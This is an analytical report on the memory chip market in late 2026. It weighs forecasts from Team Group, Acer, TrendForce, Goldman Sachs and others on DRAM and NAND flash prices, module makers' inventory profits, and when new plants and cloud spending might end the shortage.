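Three days after Chen's call, suppliers were already saying that NAND flash prices could rise no further. Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, called this a turning point after about 18 months of increases. According to Ehsan, NAND flash spot prices had been falling since mid-October, about two weeks before Chen ruled out a fall in memory prices in 2027.

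By late November, the price had fallen about 20% in total. The headline of TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) places the whole fall within two weeks, but the longer period is more plausible because the price dropped only 3.2% between the last two figures 권 reported.

The fall in contract prices that made headlines in December is weaker evidence. It concerns MLC flash, an older type that stores two bits in each memory cell and is used in memory cards and USB drives. In November, MLC cost $28.20 for 128 gigabits, or $0.22 per gigabit, about eight times as much as flash on an uncut wafer. Packaging explains only a small part of the difference. MLC is now a niche product, and its price was still 13 times what it had been in January 2025.

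The reports disagree on why it fell. Ehsan blames weak demand from PC makers, who have too much stock and are choosing cheaper parts. 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributes the fall to customers switching to other kinds of flash because MLC was expensive and in short supply. The second explanation fits MLC better, since PCs use other kinds of flash and TrendForce had predicted the switch a month earlier. Weak PC demand better explains the fall in wafer prices.

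If customers did switch for that reason, the shortage helped bring the price down, because buyers who couldn't get enough MLC redesigned their products and no longer needed it. A memory card maker can redesign its products more easily than a module maker, whose product is the memory itself.

SLC flash, which stores one bit per cell and lasts longer, was still getting more expensive. Its price rose 5–10% in October because makers of cars, industrial equipment and satellites wanted more of it.

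Data centres are the largest buyers of flash, and Chinese cloud providers cut their 2027 orders for data centre SSDs by more than North American providers added. According to 권, the Chinese providers couldn't get enough AI processors, had too many drives in stock and were slow to earn money from AI. Their cuts weakened the whole NAND flash market, although similar cuts had no visible effect on server DRAM.

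On 19 November TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in NAND contract prices from 15–20% to 8–13%, and it expected prices to start falling in early 2027. David Goeckeler, head of the flash maker SanDisk, told investors on 2 December not to pay too much attention to spot prices. He argued that data centres already make up half of the market and that the largest cloud companies don't buy on the spot market. Goeckeler had good reason to reassure investors, because SanDisk's shares were about 69% below their June record. But his argument about spot prices is sound, and Chinese orders for data centre drives are a more worrying sign for SanDisk than the price of chips for USB sticks.

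### How much do Chinese makers add?

Chen put the Chinese makers' share of DRAM at nearly 10%. Counterpoint's figure of 9% for CXMT, by far the largest of them, supports this. Counterpoint's figure is a share of revenue, so if CXMT's chips are cheaper than average, its share of the memory sold is larger.

CXMT is no longer limited to old products. By July module makers were selling DDR5 with Chinese chips, and Han (2026), in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*, linked these chips to a narrowing price gap, most likely the gap between modules with Chinese chips and modules with other chips. If so, Chinese chipmakers were raising their prices towards their rivals', as a seller would in a shortage. Their chips would then be more help to buyers who couldn't find memory than to those who couldn't afford it.

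The Chinese maker YMTC was the third-largest supplier of NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint gave it 14% of the memory shipped, behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%. YMTC also sells SSDs to consumers under its own brand, Zhitai. It is expanding its output, and TrendForce says it is becoming more flexible in price negotiations, which suggests that buyers are not competing hard for its chips.

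By a rough calculation, if the Chinese manufacturer CXMT makes 9% of the world's DRAM and raises its output by a quarter, world supply would grow by a little over 2%. That would close more than a third of the gap that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027, unless Goldman already counted the increase. The effect on buyers of PC memory would be greater, because CXMT is competing with its DDR4 and DDR5 for the customers the big three are neglecting.

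### Acer, Phison and the argument over whether memory is short

The disagreement became public in September. Jason Chen, the chairman and chief executive of the PC maker Acer, said that shortages of PC parts were easing and that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5, as Lee (2026) reported in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*. Jason Chen said that DDR4 was in surplus and sellers were discounting it because Chinese plants were producing more. Suppliers were still demanding price increases, some of which he found hard to justify.

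Pua Khein-Seng, who runs the Taiwanese company Phison, replied within days that "only Acer" wasn't suffering, according to NOWnews' *記憶體到底缺不缺？* (2026). Phison designs SSD controllers and also sells finished drives, for which it has to buy NAND flash. But a device maker suffers whether memory is too expensive or unavailable, so Pua's jibe doesn't settle whether money can buy chips.

Two other Taiwanese companies took positions in between. Transcend, a module maker like Team Group, warned in August that supply would be tighter in 2027. In November its chairman, 束崇萬, expected prices to remain on a plateau for the time being, DIGITIMES reported. Winbond's chairman, 焦佑鈞, urged restraint on prices and profits.

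| Company | What it buys and sells | View | What it would gain if others agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acer | Buys memory, sells PCs | Only high-end DDR5 is tight | Lower memory prices |
| Phison | Buys NAND flash, sells controllers and drives | Acer is the exception | Customers who accept higher prices |
| Transcend | Buys chips, sells modules and cards | Tighter supply in 2027, but flat prices for now | Little |
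| Winbond | Makes and sells chips | Prices and profits should not go too far | Customers who stay after the shortage |
| Team Group | Buys chips, sells modules and drives | Even money may not buy memory | Customers who order early |

Acer has the clearest reason to play down the shortage because it negotiates with memory makers all the time. It may also have secured its supply better than some competitors, such as MSI.

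Jason Chen's forecasts were also more cautious than the headlines. He expected Acer's memory costs to fall in 2027 but PC prices to keep rising until the second half of that year, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事*. Both can happen because a PC sold in the spring may contain memory that its maker bought months earlier. A company that only wanted to talk prices down would be unlikely to tell its customers that PCs would first become more expensive.

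Events since September have partly supported Acer. DDR4 spot prices weakened, as they would if dealers had too much of it, and NAND flash became easier to buy. But the DDR4 contract price rose in October and again in November, reaching a record. Acer's claim about DDR5 is the hardest to judge, because the spot price started to slip in late November from a very high level, and "high end" could include the server modules that are clearly scarce.

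Transcend's view deserves the most weight of the five. A module maker with chips in its warehouse profits when customers expect prices to rise, so its chairman had little to gain by telling them prices would stay flat. The August warning is consistent with the November forecast, since supply can get tighter while buyers refuse to pay more. TrendForce expected much the same for DRAM, with a continuing shortage and quarterly price rises shrinking to 0–5% by the second half of 2027.

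Winbond's call for restraint is evidence of scarcity, because a chip maker struggling to sell its output would have no need to hold down its prices.

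## What does Team Group gain from the shortage, and were its earlier warnings right?

Team Group made over three times as much profit in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, most likely because it sold memory at current prices after buying many of the chips for much less. Its recent forecasts have been right about DRAM contract prices but not about NAND flash. Most of the period they cover is still to come.

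### The third quarter of 2026

Team Group's revenue rose 33% from the second quarter, to NT$10.139 billion, TechSpot reports. Operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax, rose 46.8% to NT$4.511 billion. Net profit rose nearly 50% to NT$3.618 billion, or about $111 million.

| | Whole of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | NT$20.4 billion | NT$7.6 billion | NT$10.1 billion |
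| Operating profit | – | NT$3.1 billion | NT$4.5 billion |
| Net profit | NT$1.1 billion | NT$2.4 billion | NT$3.6 billion |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 5% | 32% | 36% |

The 2025 figures come from a weak source, PR Times' *TEAMGROUP Inc. 2025 Q4 Financial Report* (2025), a machine-made summary that presents them as fourth-quarter results. They must cover the full year, because Team Group can't have sold twice as much in one quarter of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026, when memory cost several times more. Earnings of NT$13.06 per share also fit the NT$8.60 dividend the company paid in August.

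The more than 200-fold rise in second-quarter profit that Han reported in August is less impressive than it sounds, because Team Group was barely breaking even a few months before the boom. The rise implies that the company earned no more than about NT$12 million, or roughly $370,000, in the second quarter of 2025. *Memory price surge drives profit windfall across sector* (NewMaxx, 2026), a repost of a DIGITIMES summary, reports that by November 2025 Team Group's and Adata's monthly profits were each already more than 11 times those of a year earlier.

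Revenue figures also suggest that Team Group is selling less memory than it did at the start of the year. 林 gives sales of NT$22.691 billion for January to August, including NT$3.513 billion in August, which was 38% more than in July. Subtracting revenue for the second quarter, July and August leaves about NT$9.0 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was only about 13% higher than that, while TrendForce's figures for server DDR5 imply that contract prices rose by 73–86% between the two quarters. If Team Group's prices rose as much, it sold 35–40% less memory in the third quarter than in the first.

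That would fit Chen's complaint that the company can't get enough chips. But consumers may have bought less because of the price, or Team Group may have kept chips to sell later. Team Group's prices may also have risen more slowly than server memory prices, in which case the drop in volume was smaller.

### How a module maker profits from old stock

A module maker usually has to charge roughly what its competitors charge, and their prices follow the current cost of chips. Suppose customers pay the current contract price of the 16 chips in a 32-gigabyte module plus $40, and the circuit board, assembly and shipping cost $30, so the maker's normal profit is $10. In the table, $27 and $42 are the estimated prices of a DDR5 chip in the first and second quarters of 2026, and $48 is the price Chen gave for September. The fall to $40 a chip is hypothetical.

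| Chip price when bought | Chip price when the module is sold | Price of the module | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 | $48 | $808 | $462 | $346 |
| $42 | $48 | $808 | $702 | $106 |
| $48 | $48 | $808 | $798 | $10 |
| $48 | $40 | $680 | $798 | −$118 |

The extra profit depends on how much the price rises between purchase and sale. If chips stayed at $48 for a year, the maker's profit would return to $10 per module once it had used up its older stock, even though chips would still be very expensive. If the chip price fell by one sixth, the maker would instead lose $118 per module.

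In this example, a maker that used only chips bought at $27 would keep 43% of its revenue as profit. Team Group's operating profit was 44.5% of revenue in the third quarter, so old stock alone could explain the result only if nearly all its chips dated from early 2026 or before. It probably also profited from the gap between contract and spot prices. A company that buys chips at the contract price can charge more for its modules when its customers' alternative is the spot market, where chips cost 30–50% more. That gain doesn't require prices to keep rising, but it shrinks if chip makers cut the company's allocation.

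Other module makers' results suggest that the profit from old stock is running out.

| Company | Profit in the third quarter of 2026 compared with the second |
|---|---|
| Team Group | Up nearly 50% |
| GoldKey (Taiwan) | Up 6.2% |
| Transcend (Taiwan) | Down 40% |
| Several of the largest Chinese module makers | Down sharply |

The Chinese companies' profits for the first nine months rose by as much as 300-fold, but Hsiao thinks the gain from selling cheap inventory at higher contract prices is narrowing (*China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades*, Hsiao, 2026). Transcend shipped less and paid more for its supplies (*Transcend Information’s 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*, Han, 2026). GoldKey's profit reached a record NT$1.03 billion but had almost stopped growing (*GoldKey Technology posts record 3Q26 profit as industrial share rises*, Han, 2026).

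Team Group may be a few months behind the others. Its revenue fell by about 15% in the second quarter, when TrendForce's server prices rose by more than half, so it probably sold much less memory than in the first. If it kept buying chips at the usual rate, it would have started the third quarter with a large stock bought at spring prices. Its profit would then fall too when that stock ran out. Its growing sales to businesses could also explain the difference, but GoldKey's profit grew by only 6.2% even though its industrial share also rose.

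### How much stock does Team Group hold?

Han (2026) reports in *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue* that by early September, Taiwanese module makers, including Team Group, were building up inventory for 2027. (Han calls Team Group's August revenue a record, but 林's more specific account ranks it as the company's third-highest month.) The more inventory Team Group holds, the more it stands to lose if prices fall.

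Team Group's third-quarter costs were about NT$5.6 billion, mostly for chips, so three months' worth of stock would have cost it roughly that much. Its competitor Apacer held $383 million (about NT$12.5 billion) worth of memory in July. If Team Group's stock is worth between these two amounts, a 10% fall in its value would cost the company between NT$0.56 billion and NT$1.25 billion, or 12–28% of its third-quarter operating profit.

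Accounting rules make losses appear sooner than gains. A company values its inventory at what it paid or what it expects to sell it for, whichever is lower. If chips bought at $48 rise to $60, the company reports no profit until it sells them, but if they fall to $40, it may have to report a loss while they are still in the warehouse. The most recent purchases carry the most risk, because chips bought earlier at $27 would still be worth more than they cost if the price fell to $40.

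### Business customers and the new plant

Business customers' share of revenue rose from roughly 24% to 64%, while consumers' share fell from 75% to 35%. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about NT$26.8 billion, compared with about NT$13 billion in the same months of 2025, if sales in September 2025 matched August's.

| Customers | First three quarters of 2025 | First three quarters of 2026 |
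|---|---|---|
| Businesses | About NT$3.1 billion | About NT$17.1 billion |
| Consumers | About NT$9.8 billion | About NT$9.4 billion |

Nearly all the growth therefore came from businesses, while consumers spent about as much as before. Even if Team Group's consumer prices only tripled, consumers bought about two thirds less memory from it. TechSpot describes the business sales as memory for enterprise customers and industrial control. The company told 林 in September that it would concentrate on industrial PCs, security products and edge computing, which processes data near the machine or sensor that produces it.

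Industrial customers should make Team Group's income steadier. A gamer can put off an upgrade until memory gets cheaper, but a company that builds factory controllers needs memory for each one. Industrial buyers also have more to fear from a missing chip, so they may give Chen a more alarming impression of demand in late 2026 than his 2025 customers would have.

Team Group has also bought a site of about 3,300 square metres in New Taipei City that will open in the second quarter of 2027 and raise the company's production capacity by roughly 50%, Han reports. The site will assemble modules, so it can't relieve the shortage of chips.

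The new plant's timing is odd for a company that expects to run short of chips. Suppose Team Group now has the capacity and the chips to assemble 100 modules a day. The new plant would raise its capacity to 150, but if its chip supply fell by 40%, it could make only 60 and would leave more than half of its capacity idle. Chen expects the worst shortage to last until the end of June 2027, so the plant would open just before supply started to improve. Management may want to be ready for that, or it may expect to get more chips than chip makers' notices indicate. Testing and assembling server and industrial memory may also require equipment that the existing plant lacks. Management evidently doesn't expect the company to be short of chips for years.

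### Does Team Group benefit from warning of a shortage?

Customers who believe memory will soon be unavailable order earlier and argue less about the price. If enough buyers believe it, their orders push up prices and increase the value of Team Group's inventory. Investors may also pay more for the company's shares if they expect the boom to last until 2028, and Chen made that forecast to them on an earnings call.

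As a buyer, however, Team Group would prefer cheap chips, and public warnings of a shortage give Samsung and its competitors another reason to charge more. A module maker with a full warehouse gains from higher prices at first, but it then has to pay the new price to replace the chips it sells. Team Group therefore has the most reason to talk prices up when it has just built up stock, as it was doing in September.

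As its stock grew between August and November, Team Group moved its earliest date for the end of the shortage about half a year later. Although the timing looks suspicious, a buyer with no stock could have made the same change, because Samsung was already signing five-year agreements in July and, in the weeks between the two forecasts, chip makers notified module makers that 2027 shipments would be lower.

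Building up stock also shows that the company believes its own warning to some extent. If management expected prices to fall in early 2027, it would want to sell its chips before then. But the stock doesn't show that the warning is accurate, because companies also hold a lot of stock at the top of a boom, when most of them expect the boom to continue.

As a regular buyer, Chen knows more about Team Group's own supply than about the whole market in 2028. Telling investors that the company can't get enough chips wouldn't obviously raise its share price, since it can't increase sales without them. In August, 三立新聞網 described Team Group as working closely with chip makers to secure a stable supply, but three months later Chen admitted that its contracts fell short.

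Adata sees a somewhat different market. It is a much larger company, with revenue of NT$17.06 billion in October, up 8.5% from September. But it expects fourth-quarter revenue to be lower than third-quarter revenue because customers are making year-end inventory adjustments, according to Han (2026), in *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas*. Customers would be unlikely to let their stocks run down if they feared that they would soon be unable to buy memory at any price. This is only modest evidence against Chen's warning, because some customers may reduce their stocks every December and Adata still expects a better year than 2025.

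Transcend's chairman, who expects prices to stay flat for now, made his forecast after a quarter in which the company's profit fell 40%. Chen's forecast followed a quarter in which Team Group's profit rose by half. Each forecast matches the company's recent results, which may have influenced the speakers more than any wish to mislead.

### What happened after the earlier forecasts

Module makers expected a long shortage well before Chen's call. In November 2025, Adata predicted that supply would stay tight through 2026 and worried that shipments for consumer products might fall, Han reports in *ADATA forecasts tight memory supply through 2026 amid rising DDR5 prices*. Adata had the same reasons as Team Group to talk up the market, and it was right about DRAM. Team Group's forecasts from August and September 2026 are harder to judge because only three or four months have passed.

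| Date | Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Adata) | Tight supply through 2026 | Chip makers were still rationing server DRAM | Right for DRAM |
| August 2026 (Team Group) | DRAM shortage through 2027 | Server DRAM was still scarce | On course, with a year to go |
| 11 September 2026 (Team Group) | Memory prices will go on rising | DRAM contract prices rose, but NAND flash spot prices fell from mid-October | Partly right |
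| Mid-September 2026 (Team Group) | Very few chips in the first half of 2027 | Deliveries for 2027 had not begun | Too early to judge |

Even if Team Group's August forecast comes true, the company will deserve little credit for foresight, because TrendForce expected the same that month.

Chen's September forecast was bolder, and it proved wrong for NAND flash within about five weeks. He spoke of memory in general, so the fall in flash prices counts against him even if he mainly meant DRAM. He was right about DRAM contract prices, but not about DRAM spot prices.

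It is too early to judge the claim that "this time is really different." People have reason to say so in every boom, and earlier memory booms ended in gluts. Long-term agreements and AI demand set this boom apart, but it won't be clear whether they prevent a glut until the new plants open.

A forecaster who always expects higher prices will also be right for most of a boom. Predicting the end of the boom would be a better test of Team Group's judgment, but DRAM contract prices have not yet started to fall.

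### How KGI's forecast compares

KGI has no memory to sell, yet its price forecast was much too low. On 20 November 2025 it predicted that the contract price of a DDR5 chip would roughly double, from $8.90 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $17.20 a year later. KGI didn't specify the chip's size, but its starting price is so close to the $8.70 Chen gave for October 2025 that both prices are almost certainly for a 16-gigabit chip. Chen's figure for September 2026 was $48, 2.8 times KGI's forecast for the following quarter. The price had probably passed $17.20 by the end of March 2026.

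Because KGI underestimated prices, its forecasts for PCs and phones were wrong too.

| | KGI's forecast for 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the memory in a phone | Up 50–60% | Up more than 300% in a year (IDC, August 2026) |
| PC shipments | Down 2% | Down 13.9% (IDC's latest forecast) |
| Phone shipments | Down 2% | Down 14.0% (IDC, December 2026) |

KGI did warn that memory prices might rise by a different amount. It also got the direction right in every row, including its view that higher prices would hurt phone and PC sales.

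An error this large shows how little even a professional forecaster could predict a year ahead, and Chen's date for a balanced market is almost two years away. KGI had nothing to gain from a shortage, while Adata held a large stock of chips, yet Adata's November 2025 prediction of tight supply was a better guide to 2026 than KGI's price forecast.

But KGI risked more than Team Group did by publishing a price and a date, so anyone can work out how wrong its forecast was. Chen's September forecast that prices would keep rising didn't include a price, so it would have been just as correct if they had risen much less.

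## When will supply catch up with demand?

Chen expects the market to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, which falls between the other main forecasts for DRAM. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling early in 2028, while SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. NAND flash will probably recover in 2027. New factories can't add much DRAM before 2028, so the forecasts depend mostly on how much cloud providers keep buying.

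### Why a new memory plant takes years

A memory plant needs clean rooms, sealed halls with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. A new clean room takes several years to reach large-scale production, according to a summary of a TrendForce study on the website of GII Research, which sells market reports. After building the room, the chip maker has to wait for its machines, install them and adjust each one. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) attributes the delay to equipment deliveries, construction and the long production cycle of advanced chips.

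Even a finished plant starts slowly. At first, many of the chips on each wafer don't work, and engineers need months to find the faults and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a plant can process 100,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one. It starts 10,000 wafers in July 2027, then raises that number by 10,000 each month until it is full in April 2028.

| Year | Wafers finished | Share of a full year's capacity |
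|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60,000 | 5% |
| 2028 | 990,000 | 83% |

Low yields would further reduce the number of usable chips, especially in the first year. A plant that opens in the middle of 2027 therefore does almost nothing for a buyer who is short of chips that year. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the same timetable for the whole industry, with new DRAM plants increasing production meaningfully only from the second half of 2027 and adding substantial output only in 2028.

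Until then, makers have to get more out of their existing plants. They are moving to newer production processes, which fit more bits on a wafer, and switching lines between products less often. According to GII Research's summary, some had also begun to move capacity from HBM back to DDR5. This is quicker than building a plant but leaves less HBM for AI processors.

Makers could have more capacity now if they had started building earlier. TrendForce (November 2025) reported that many NAND flash makers, made cautious by years of booms and slumps, would spend their 2026 budgets mainly on better processes rather than new capacity. By August 2026 they had resumed expansion, with new plants due in 2027 and 2028, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026).

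### What Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are building

The big three had announced these DRAM plants by the end of 2025:

| Maker | Plant | Plan at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | First plant at Yongin, South Korea | Finished in May 2027 |
| Micron | First new plant in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung | Fifth plant at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | In operation in 2028 |
| Micron | Second new plant in Idaho | In operation by the end of 2028 |
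| Micron | First plant in New York State | Supply from 2030 |

The dates are about a year old, and record prices have since given the makers good reason to build faster. They also mark when a plant opens or makes its first wafers, well before it produces in volume. If Micron's first Idaho plant started in mid-2027 and increased output like the plant in the example, it would reach full production in spring 2028, and customers would receive that output in the summer.

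That is close to Chen's date. Harvard professor Willy Shih gave much the same dates for volume production as TrendForce, but neither can know how many chips customers will want by then.

### How the DRAM forecasts compare

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | June | Supply may start to ease from 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | June | Supply 5.9% short of demand in 2027 and 3.9% short in 2028 |
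| SK Hynix | October | Shortage until 2030 |
| Team Group | 2 November | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Counterpoint | Reported on 18 November | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | 27 November | Prices level in the second half of 2027 and falling from early 2028 |

SK Hynix has the most to gain from its forecast because it is asking customers to reserve memory for three to five years, and they are more likely to sign if they expect a shortage until 2030. Its order book gives it information that outsiders lack, but the figures it has disclosed about its agreements stop at 2028 and provide little evidence about demand in 2029.

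The best argument for a shortage that long is that large new uses for AI may emerge. TechInsights notes that current demand models mostly leave out humanoid robots and autonomous industrial systems. If these spread as fast as generative AI did, memory demand could exceed forecasts late in the decade. Such rapid adoption is far from certain, however, and new plants will be opening in the same years.

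Micron sells the same products as SK Hynix and also wants long-term agreements, yet it suggested that relief might come about two years sooner. Micron's forecast deserves more weight because it goes slightly against the company's own interests. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) has a headline that is fair to SK Hynix but not to Micron, whose date is much the same as TrendForce's.

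Counterpoint's forecast, which looks like the most optimistic, covers prices rather than supply. According to EconoTimes, Counterpoint expected smaller price increases through March 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year. But prices can level off because phone and PC makers have given up trying to buy chips, while chip makers still turn other customers away. If that happened, Chen would still be right about 2027.

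Goldman and TrendForce both expect the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, but they disagree on its size. For 2026, Goldman put the shortfall at 5.0% and TrendForce at 1–2%. They may count demand differently, for example if only one of them includes customers who would buy at a lower price. If TrendForce is right, a fairly small increase in supply or drop in orders would end the shortage.

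### How TrendForce changed its forecast

In July TrendForce expected DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027 and demand to move further ahead of supply. In August it added a forecast that the first half of 2027 would be the worst part of the year.

By 18 November, TrendForce expected a much slower rise. EconoTimes reported that at an event in Seoul, TrendForce forecast a range of price changes for ordinary DRAM in each quarter of 2027. The last two columns show the resulting prices, with the fourth quarter of 2026 set to 100.

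| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 105 | 110 |
| Second | 3–8% | 108 | 119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108 | 125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108 | 131 |

DRAM would therefore cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Buyers would find that painful in most years, but it is small compared with the rise in 2026.

A week later, on 25 November, TrendForce said prices might not rise in the second half of 2027, which would limit the year's increase to 8–19%. It also cut its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1,153 billion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce lowered the forecast because Chinese cloud providers had cut their orders, but it still expected DRAM to be short throughout the year because North American providers took those chips, according to *TrendForce знизила прогноз виручки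 ринку пам'яті на 2027 рік* (2026) in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

Even after the cut, TrendForce's forecast is 28% higher than the $903.3 billion it expected in May (TrendForce, 2026). It must have raised the figure between May and November and then reversed part of the increase.

The new forecast for 2027 is 69% above 2026 revenue, mostly because revenue rose so much during 2026. It doesn't mean TrendForce expects another steep rise in prices. The forecast implies revenue of about $682 billion in 2026. The industry took in roughly $97 billion, $155 billion and $193 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves about $238 billion for the fourth. If revenue stayed at $238 billion a quarter, the total for 2027 would be about $950 billion, already 40% more than in 2026. The rest would have to come from higher HBM prices, more output and the modest price rises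 in the table.

In August, Gartner forecast that all memory, including NAND flash, would bring in $1,076 billion in 2027, far less than the $1,572 billion that TrendForce's November figures for DRAM and NAND flash add up to. Gartner's forecast implies growth of 28%, about half the growth implied by TrendForce's figures.

### Two paths for DRAM in 2028

On 27 November TrendForce published a main forecast and a pessimistic one. Since early in the fourth quarter, supply-chain companies had been reviewing their 2027 and 2028 production and sales plans, and DRAM purchases had slowed slightly, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

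The Japanese phone site that published すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) gives TrendForce's reasons for the new caution:

- The results of the American midterm elections might slow the building of data centres.
- Nvidia might change how it helps to finance "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI processors.
- The US Commerce Department had restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required chip foundries to get permission before sending restricted advanced chips to Chinese design companies.

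All three could lower demand for DRAM by reducing the number of AI servers that customers install. None of them is a change in the supply of memory.

| | Chen | TrendForce's main forecast | TrendForce's pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM prices in 2027 | No fall | Smaller rises, then possibly level | Falling from the fourth quarter |
| DRAM in 2028 | Balance in the second half at the earliest | Prices of all products fall from the first quarter | Prices fall faster |

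The main forecast assumes that DRAM output keeps growing strongly from 2026 to 2028 and that server shipments grow more slowly in 2028. In the pessimistic forecast, server makers cut their purchases, companies throughout the supply chain use up stock instead of buying, and neoclouds merge or reduce their investment. Tighter American export rules could make this worse.

Chen and TrendForce's main forecast agree on DRAM prices in 2027. They do disagree about 2028, but by less than it seems, since the first quarter of 2028 is at most six months before Chen's earliest date. A chip maker with customers waiting has no reason to cut its prices, so a fall in the price of every kind of DRAM would strongly suggest that makers had stopped rationing. すまほん!! says only that the shortage would ease, so some products could stay hard to get for a few more months.

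TrendForce could misjudge the exact quarter in which the boom ends, since it has already underestimated the boom's size. At the start of 2026 it expected DRAM revenue of $404.3 billion for the year, according to DRAMeXchange, but its November forecast implies a figure 69% higher.

### Why NAND flash should recover first

TrendForce expects NAND flash contract prices to stay level or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and the whole market to start declining in the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). In July it had expected prices to come under pressure only in the second half of the year. If Chen meant NAND flash as well as DRAM, the forecast contradicts his claim that memory prices would show no downward trend in 2027.

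TrendForce expects NAND flash output to rise by 25–30% in 2027 as makers spend $29.9 billion on plants and equipment, 26.7% more than in 2026, according to 권. Makers will build more layers of memory cells on each chip and sell more flash that stores four bits in each cell instead of the usual three, which gets a third more memory from the same number of cells. DRAM makers can't increase output in these ways, and they also have to divert wafers to HBM.

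Demand is weak, partly because of the Chinese cuts in SSD orders. Phone and PC makers have also used up their stocks of cheap memory and will put less flash in each device to limit the rise in its price, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

TrendForce still expects NAND flash revenue to grow by 29% in 2027. Revenue can grow even while prices fall, because prices rose so much during 2026. If a chip cost $10 in January 2026 and $30 in December, and averaged $20 for the year, its price could fall to an average of $24 in 2027 and still be a fifth higher than the 2026 average. A company comparing its annual bills might not notice that prices had started falling.

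The decline isn't certain. In July, TrendForce said a breakthrough in AI agents could create enough demand for fast SSDs to absorb much of the new supply. By November, though, orders were moving in the other direction.

### How much depends on cloud spending

Cloud providers could end the DRAM shortage just by raising their budgets less than forecasters expect. In August, TrendForce expected the large providers to spend 50% more in 2027.

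By a rough calculation, a 10% drop in server demand would end the shortage. Goldman forecasts that in 2027 makers can supply 94.1 units of DRAM for every 100 that customers want. Servers account for about 60 of those 100, so the drop would cut total demand to about 94 units. If memory orders rise and fall in proportion to budgets, spending growth of 35% instead of 50% would produce that 10% drop.

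In practice the shortage would end more slowly, because many cloud providers have binding agreements to take the memory they reserved, and phone makers would buy some of the chips that others no longer wanted. Still, 35% growth would be enormous in most industries, and someone could forecast it without being pessimistic about AI.

In July TrendForce noted that a few providers already had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in and had to borrow or use savings. It called their future investment a key uncertainty. Morgan Stanley estimates that global cloud capital spending will reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half going to memory, according to a September headline on 第一财经. Memory spending would then exceed $600 billion, or at least 38% of the DRAM and NAND flash revenue TrendForce expects that year.

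Providers can also keep installing AI servers but put less memory in each. In August TrendForce suggested they might choose smaller server modules, ask for less HBM on future AI chips, or consider chips with an AI model built permanently into their circuits. Such a chip wouldn't have to read the model's weights from memory, though its owner couldn't replace the model with a newer one.

Part of the demand in 2026 may be stockpiling. TrendForce reported on 9 July that a shortage of CPUs had slowed server assembly in the second quarter, so DRAM piled up at American cloud providers. Later that month it said that customers were buying early to protect themselves, which made the shortage worse. The North American providers that took the chips Chinese customers gave up may have needed them for servers or wanted a reserve for 2027. A reserve would let them buy less later.

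High memory prices have driven many phone and PC buyers out of the market, and manufacturers of those devices would use more memory again if it got cheaper. They would absorb some of the first surplus and slow the fall in prices, but they couldn't make up for the lost demand if cloud providers stopped buying altogether.

### What investors expect

Investors began to expect the end of the boom while DRAM prices were still rising. Chip shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and SanDisk's lost more than two thirds of their value after June. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall during the company's best year if they expect a slump afterwards.

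Goldman Sachs made this argument in a report titled "strong 2027, cautious 2028", according to 第一财经. In late November it sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares, but said 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years. Its view of 2027 supports Chen, while its caution about 2028 is closer to TrendForce's view.

The Chinese broker GF Securities was more relaxed. It lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM prices because of some order cuts from China, but still recommended Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung because DRAM and HBM are important to their businesses, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). It expected DRAM to hold up better than NAND flash. That would help explain why SanDisk, which makes no DRAM, did so badly.

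Share prices are a poor guide to whether a module maker will get its chips in March 2027. They also reflect doubts about AI profits in general, and investors were evidently wrong about SanDisk at least once in 2026, in June or December.

### Do memory booms end when new supply arrives?

Herbst reports Shih's warning that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. Past slumps mostly support this, but new supply did the most damage when demand weakened at the same time.

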